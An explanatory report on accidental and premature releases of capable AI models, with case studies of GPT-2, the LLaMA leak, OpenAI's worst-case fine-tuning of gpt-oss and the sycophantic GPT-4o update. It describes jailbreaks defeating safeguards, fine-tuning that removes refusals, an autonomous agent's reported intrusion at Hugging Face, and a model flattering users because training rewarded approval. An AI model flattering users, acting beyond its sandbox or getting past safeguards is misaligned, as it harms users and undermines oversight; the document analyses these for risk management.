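# Accidental and premature release of capable AI models

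## What counts as accidental or premature release

A release is accidental or premature when a capable AI model reaches the outside world before anyone has good reason to think it is safe. It is accidental if the model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its actions reach the outside world without the developer having decided that they should. It is premature if the developer deliberately launches the model while the evidence of safety or the safeguards are still inadequate for what the model can do. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing or enabling serious harm. Both kinds of release matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

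### Models and their weights

A general-purpose model can write text, produce code, answer questions or operate a computer. It gains these abilities through training rather than having each one programmed separately. The developer runs large amounts of data through the model, and the training process adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI developers, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

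Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs very little, and they fit on a few hard drives. Those of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, take up about 1.3 terabytes, according to *Beyond Release* by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025). The same paper estimates that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even in compressed form, cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, though people can rent machines instead, and some smaller models derived from DeepSeek's run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release, which determines whether something is available, from access, which depends on whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. A leak of a very large model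 first helps groups that already have these.

California law counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. This threshold is convenient but can miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026, the chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic disclosed that training most of the Claude models it released that year took less computing than that. A definition based on capability avoids this gap but is vaguer.

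### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the "open" versus "closed" distinction common in public argument with six levels, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. Staged release is really a schedule in which the developer opens access in steps, with time between them to watch for harm, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 over nine months. Solaiman also treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as separate from the technical form of access, since a developer can gate either a website or a download. The table below combines her gradient with the similar scale in the *International AI Safety Report*.

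| Option | What outsiders can do | Example | Developer's remaining control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment only | Nothing directly; staff run the model for research, testing or work | Flamingo (Google) | Complete |
| Restricted access | Chosen organisations or verified users send it requests | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Can monitor, change, revoke, shut down |
| Public hosted service | Anyone can use it through an app or website | Midjourney v7 | The same, with many more users to watch |
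| Public programming interface (API) | Anyone can connect their own software to it, and sometimes train it further | Claude 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same, though other products now depend on it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can run, modify and share it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | None over copies |
| Fully open | The same, with training data and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | None over copies |

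The largest step in this table is to downloadable weights. A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. It can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A developer can also keep a model closed and open it later, but it cannot reverse an open release.

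An open-weight release is not careless merely because nobody can reverse it, since developers have good reasons to release weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists benefits including outside scrutiny, cheaper research, use on private or sensitive data, adaptation to neglected languages, and an advantage for security teams that want to run a capable model on their own machines.

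### Misuse, theft and weapons

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with a model, however they obtained it. It can follow a release based on sound evidence, and a premature release doesn't always lead to it. Tse and colleagues also distinguish misuse from accidents, but the accidents they describe happen after a deliberate release. For example, a customer might train a model further on harmless data and unintentionally weaken its safeguards, or a flaw in one popular model might spread into the many products built on it. An accidental release is an earlier failure to control who gets the model.

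Deliberate military use is the intended use of AI by armed forces, for example to select targets or guide weapons. It may kill far more people than any leak has, but the harm comes from a system doing what its users wanted. Similarly, California's law excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Theft is a less clear case because the thief acts deliberately. It still counts as an accidental release because the company lost control of the weights through a security lapse, without deciding to release them. The same applies when a trusted user passes on a password or a file. Solaiman observed that a developer offering gated downloads cannot fully monitor whether recipients share their screens, their credentials or the weights themselves.

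Legal definitions do not settle these borderline cases. California law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and it excludes sharing whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers without deploying it. A model that only staff use is not deployed either, although the law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. If such a model caused damage elsewhere, the developer would have had an accident without having legally deployed the model.

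### Premature by what standard?

Calling a launch premature requires a standard of evidence, and developers don't share one. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted rule for when to release the weights of an advanced model. One company could freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company considered that model too dangerous to open.

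One way to judge whether a release is premature is by the company's own rules, which it has at least agreed to. Many developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability set in advance that call for stronger protections once a model reaches them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set limits of acceptable risk and check them at every major decision to go ahead or stop. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies use thresholds in different ways. Some halt a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards at each successive one. Often the rules include no margin for errors in the tests. Two companies could get the same worrying result, follow their own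 rules, and make opposite decisions about release.

Premature release cannot be defined as release without proof of safety either, because every frontier launch would then count as premature. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model, Claude Opus 4.6, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

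Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Other industries have used them for decades. Safety cases help by giving critics specific claims to challenge, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that no safety case can rule out a danger nobody has thought of, and that a tidy document may create false confidence.

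It seems more useful to ask whether the evidence was good enough for the particular kind of release. The evidence needed depends heavily on whether the release can be reversed. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower thresholds for concern for open-weight models, because safeguards and restricted access can reduce some of the risk of a hosted model. Toh and Jain add that testing a published model reveals little about the altered versions that others will make from it. The same test results could therefore be enough to justify offering a model as a hosted public service but far from enough to justify releasing its weights for download.

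A developer can also defend a release on the grounds that equally capable models are already available, so the marginal risk may be small. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The defense is often fair, but it depends on agreeing what the world would look like without the release, which Zhang notes is difficult. A series of small increases in risk can also add up to a large one, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

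Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a release was accidental or premature. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. By the same reasoning, a bad outcome does not prove that the people who approved a launch ignored what they knew.

### How a model gets out

There are six main routes, and they leave the developer with very different powers to repair the damage.

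When a developer publishes weights too soon, it can do almost nothing about the copies people have already downloaded. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, which deters many casual users but not determined ones. The developer can release a corrected version, but it benefits only those who choose to install it.

Weights can also leak, or an intruder can steal them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The leak mainly disrupted the company's release schedule. Losing the weights of a model that the developer meant to keep closed would be much worse, because a thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the commercial or legal pressures on a legitimate company. The *International AI Safety Report* recorded no confirmed public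 case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. After a theft, the developer can fix its security but cannot retrieve the copies, and it may not know that any exist if the thief keeps quiet.

A premature public launch is far easier to correct, provided that the developer keeps the weights. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the developer can block some users, cap the number of requests, remove or filter certain abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few customers relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate more to withdraw a model once other businesses had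 built products on it, since a shutdown breaks those products and sends the customers to competitors. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what users have already done with its outputs.

Outsiders may gain access to a restricted programme. Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release because of its ability to attack computer systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a group of users had reached it anyway, apparently by guessing where it was located. If intruders can use a model but don't have its weights, the developer can cut them off and search its logs for what they asked, but they keep any answers they received.

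Safeguards can fail after launch, usually because someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Jailbreaks are common. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. O'Brien and colleagues explain that a model can also become more dangerous after its release when people connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. A developer that hosts its model can repair the filters and ban the attackers, but it can't impose a repair on weights that people have downloaded. Whether the launch was premature depends on whether the developer had reason to expect the failure, and developers nearly always have some reason to expect jailbreaks.

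In the last route, a model acts beyond its test environment without being released. Developers usually test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what they can affect. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported on an intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, that involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model the company had not yet released. Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack. A developer in this position can stop its model at once because it still controls the model, but it has no such control over the effects on other people's computers. Outsiders also have little information with which to judge the decisions that led to such an incident. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how companies approve internal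 deployment than about how they approve releases, even though the most advanced systems often run internally first.

### Five questions for each case

Because the routes differ so much, a comparison of actual incidents needs the same questions each time.

1. Who decided? It may have been an executive, a safety team or a government. An accident has decisions behind it as well, such as who could copy the files or how tightly to seal a test environment.
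2. On what evidence? What counts is what the people responsible knew, or could have found out, at the time.
3. Behind which controls? These include limits on access, filters, the security of the weights and the walls of the sandbox. Some may have held while others failed.
4. How fast did anyone notice the failure? It also matters who noticed, because a developer that learns of a problem from a journalist or a victim was not watching closely enough, or had no means of watching.
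5. Could anyone reverse it? Access, copies and harm need separate answers here. A company may restore its control over a model within hours and still have no remedy for the people whom the model, or its users, have already hurt.

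## GPT-2, LLaMA and gpt-oss: releasing the weights

Publishing weights is the only kind of release a developer can't take back. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before deciding to publish the ordinary version.

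### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. A good sample usually took a few tries, though, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

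*Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it was trying only to gain time.

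In May OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones. Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so the company could use its experience with each version as evidence about the next. The credibility scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated GPT-2's writing.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) | What OpenAI published with it |
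|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A report on misuse and detection, a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A stronger detector |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described how OpenAI looked for misuse between releases. They divided potential misusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers, then watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there were discussing how to misuse GPT-2, though most understood little about the technology,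 and the researchers found no working code and no campaign. They thought media attention had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger versions before it published them. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and got consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI wrote in August that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and its best one recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. A detector that also misclassified 5% of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

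Even so, OpenAI published the full model in November. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and the Cornell scores suggested that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one already available.

From the start, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who studied language processing reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw no motive for secrecy except publicity. In a post that Packt Hub reprinted, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, joked in a post reprinted by The Next Web that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

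Hugh Zhang made a more careful case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to chemical weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone. But a deceptive technology loses much of its power once the public knows what it can do, as happened with Photoshop, and wide release spreads that knowledge. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse, pointing out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

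Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate GPT-2 as a recent Brown University graduate, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). At the time, large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had generated.

Others defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient, argued that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

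The critics seem to have been right about the size of the danger. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had found a campaign that used any version of it. It is less clear that the delay was a mistake, because OpenAI had admitted its uncertainty, set a date to review the decision, and collected evidence that it could not have had in February. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. That judgement still seems fair.

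### LLaMA: approved researchers, then everyone

By early 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were keeping the weights of their newest models private. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, announced a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, meant partly for researchers who lacked large computing budgets. Meta did share the weights, but only with applicants it approved case by case, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Academics and researchers in government, civil society and industry could apply.

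On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to download LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread through BitTorrent, which has no central server to switch off because people download pieces of each file from one another. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then publicly available. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked.

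Meta told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also tried to remove copies, and on 20 March it sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which applied it to a network of 403 code repositories. Meta made a similar request to Hugging Face, where a staff member with the username osanseviero publicly asked both sides to explain themselves. These requests made LLaMA harder to find, but they could not remove copies from private computers or BitTorrent.

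People quickly adapted the model to run on ordinary hardware, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop, and someone else ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the episode could have happened without the leak, which suggests that approving who can download a model is a weak safeguard when the model will do almost anything people ask.

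US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with seemingly minimal protections and without any meaningful assessment of what would happen if it spread. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, but LLaMA wrote it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own computers and letting researchers send requests to it.

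The senators also acknowledged that open models prevent a few companies from dominating the field and help outsiders find flaws. They gave little evidence of actual harm. They cited people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford research chatbot built on LLaMA that its creators withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators did not claim that Alpaca came from the leaked copy.

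VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. It also quoted experts who considered the letter a threat to open-source AI. Meta later released a successor, Llama 2, and VentureBeat described the company as increasing its commitment to openness while the senators' questions were still pending.

The LLaMA leak was an accidental release, because Meta had decided to share the weights with approved researchers and not with the public. The senators had good grounds for calling it predictable, though. Every recipient held a complete copy, so one leak was enough to make the weights public. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Vetting can lower each person's chance of leaking the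 files, but each added recipient raises the overall chance.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the outcome was worse than full openness or full secrecy. LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public, but any malicious user who looked for it could get it.

### gpt-oss: training for harm before release

For several years after GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of any language model as strong as its main products. In 2025 it planned to release an open-weight reasoning model over the summer, then postponed it twice. Explaining the second delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, 2025). OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller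 gpt-oss-20b, in August.

Developers had usually tested open-weight models by checking whether they refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI therefore did what an attacker might do and fine-tuned a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b for harm. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower set of tasks.

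The hypothetical attacker was a skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and worked in two steps.

1. **Removing refusals.** The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities stayed about the same.
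2. **Adding dangerous skills.** For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The team compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It chose o3 because OpenAI had judged that model to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

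Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that textbooks tend to omit, but lower on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

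The hacking results were much weaker, with the altered model scoring below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks that required a long sequence of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Letting the model browse the web helped it in only 4% of cases, and other techniques for getting more out of it added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, so extra hacking training helped little. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed inside someone else's system.

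Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The test was better than counting refusals, but the team did not fine-tune the Chinese models. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and a determined group might find better methods. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results were too noisy to separate the models.

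The comparison with o3 also needs care, because two models with the same score can pose different risks. The team tested a version of o3 without refusals for biology, to represent an attacker who had got past its safeguards. A real attacker would have to get past them repeatedly while OpenAI was watching, whereas someone with an altered copy of gpt-oss would face neither obstacle.

### What a developer loses when people copy the weights

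Most of a developer's safeguards depend on hosting the model itself, because every request then passes through computers it controls. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on other computers, where those safeguards no longer apply.

The developer first loses the ability to **monitor** use. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer does not receive the requests or the answers. It cannot notice a series of suspicious questions or trace a harmful output to an account. Tse and colleagues add that the developer also loses any reliable way to label AI-generated content, since users can remove watermarks or never apply them.

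The developer cannot **revoke** access to a local copy, because running it requires no account that a hosting company could close. The developer can still enforce its licence, but only against people it can identify and take to court. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited military applications.

After the weights are released, users can decline updates, so anyone who wants to keep a flaw, such as a jailbreak, can stay with the old version. Some safeguards, such as a separate filter that checks each answer, are not part of the weights. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in its own test. One person can do this and share the result with thousands of others who lack the skill.

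**Shutdown** is no longer possible, because the model still works wherever someone has kept a copy. Meta found copies or links in 403 GitHub repositories, but there could be others outside GitHub.

The developer therefore has to build safeguards into the model before release. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A model trained without dangerous material has less dangerous knowledge for users to extract. The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging, because the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets.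 The data for o4-mini had not had the same reduction.

### Marginal risk and the narrowing gap

Losing control of a model matters only to the extent that people can do harm with it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add. Zhang calls the concept central to many risk analyses.

The argument requires a separate comparison for each threat. In phishing, for example, criminals send fraudulent messages to steal passwords. An open-weight model can write these messages, but so can the criminals themselves and other models that anyone can download. Email filters and security checks work the same way whoever wrote the message. An analyst should therefore count only the extra attacks that succeed because of the new model, given these alternatives and defences. If that number is small, withholding the weights prevents little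 harm and gives up the benefits of openness.

Releasing the weights has substantial benefits. Some safety research, including much of the work on how models arrive at their answers, requires direct access to them. Security testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same files. Open weights also let smaller companies and poorer countries build on advanced models without depending on a few foreign firms. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but note that there are still few studies of the economic benefits.

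The marginal-risk argument looks strong in hindsight for GPT-2 and LLaMA. Several groups could reproduce GPT-2, and the senators who investigated LLaMA found little serious harm to cite. OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-oss, since another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version on most biology tests.

The usual reply is that open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months. Zhang gives two examples. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 and about the same as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on many reasoning tests, and in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 set a new standard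 for searching and browsing the web. Benchmarks may overstate how good some of these models are, and the gap varies by ability, but it is clearly narrowing.

A smaller gap between open-weight models and the frontier weakens the argument. When an open-weight model trails far behind, its abilities have long been public and defenders have had time to adapt. But the only models comparable to one near the frontier may be closed, with developers who monitor users and block attacks. Releasing the weights then makes an important difference, even if the model sets no test records, because people can use its abilities without those safeguards. A shorter gap also makes it less useful to restrict a dangerous hosted model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because defenders may have only months before a similar model is available for download.

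Comparing each release only with the previous one also allows small increases in risk to add up. If a developer considers an increase of two points on some test of dangerous ability too small to matter, ten releases in a row could each pass this standard and together raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also warned that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High threshold. The fact that the previous model had almost reached the threshold would then be a poor justification for releasing one that did.

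Marginal risk still seems the right place to start, because banning abilities that everyone already has would achieve nothing. But it needs to be paired with an absolute limit on risk, and the comparison with existing models should include their safeguards as well as their scores.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a good standard for release has to work across many developers, because any one of them can make a capability public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people or organisations can each take an action alone, and each has to judge whether it is harmful. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic judgement, which is often the most mistaken one.

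Suppose that five developers have similar models and that publishing the weights of any of them would be harmful. Each developer examines the evidence independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. Each therefore has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

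No developer in this example is careless or malicious. With ten developers, the risk rises to 65%. To bring the risk for five developers back down to 10%, each would need to be wrong only about 2% of the time.

In practice, developers' errors are correlated because developers use many of the same benchmarks, hire from the same small field and read the same research. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25%.

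Correlated errors make it less likely that at least one developer releases a harmful model, but they also make agreement among developers weaker evidence that a release is safe. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful release, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent. It is 1 in 10 when their errors are perfectly correlated, because whenever one developer errs, they all do. A shared influence such as competition can also make every developer worse at judging. If it raised each error rate to 20%, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 20% with perfect correlation and 67% with independent errors.

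Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. GPT-2 was an early example of this situation. CSET recounts how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, replicated the model and announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's strategy. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. The Brown University group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. This did little damage because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but it meant that Leahy's restraint could not keep the capability private.

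A cautious majority can also be wrong, and if a release would be beneficial, waiting for general agreement delays the benefits. The case for deferring is strongest when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. It is also strongest before the first release, because after one developer has published, the others can truthfully say that their own models add little risk.

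## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update shipped despite testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers thought something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI could still undo this bad decision because it had never released the model's weights, and it withdrew the update within days.

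Besides complimenting users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or make them rely too much on the chatbot.

### How the training changed

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, it took a base model already trained on large amounts of data and taught it to imitate good answers. It then used reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring the model's answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much each signal counts.

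The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a fairly small change in weighting can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

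### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reported that the company took the handful that had scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested them on users. The most popular was a version that staff called HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
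|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
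| A/B test, which compares versions on small groups of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the launch process. This was a serious gap, because staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

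OpenAI used approval from users both to train the model and to judge it, so the A/B test was not independent evidence that the update was good. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees cited by Khaleej Times. But if people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training makes the model more flattering, and the extra approval then looks like an improvement in the A/B test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it instead of giving better answers. To detect this, OpenAI would have needed a measure that flattery could not improve, such as how often the model corrected users who were wrong.

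The trial also covered too short a period. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's agreeable answers at first and still be worse off after confiding in it for months.

Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A trial with 5,000 users would have about a 61% chance of including nobody who was harmed, and if it did include one such person, their rating would barely affect the average. Among 500 million users, the same rate would mean 50,000 people seriously harmed.

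### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

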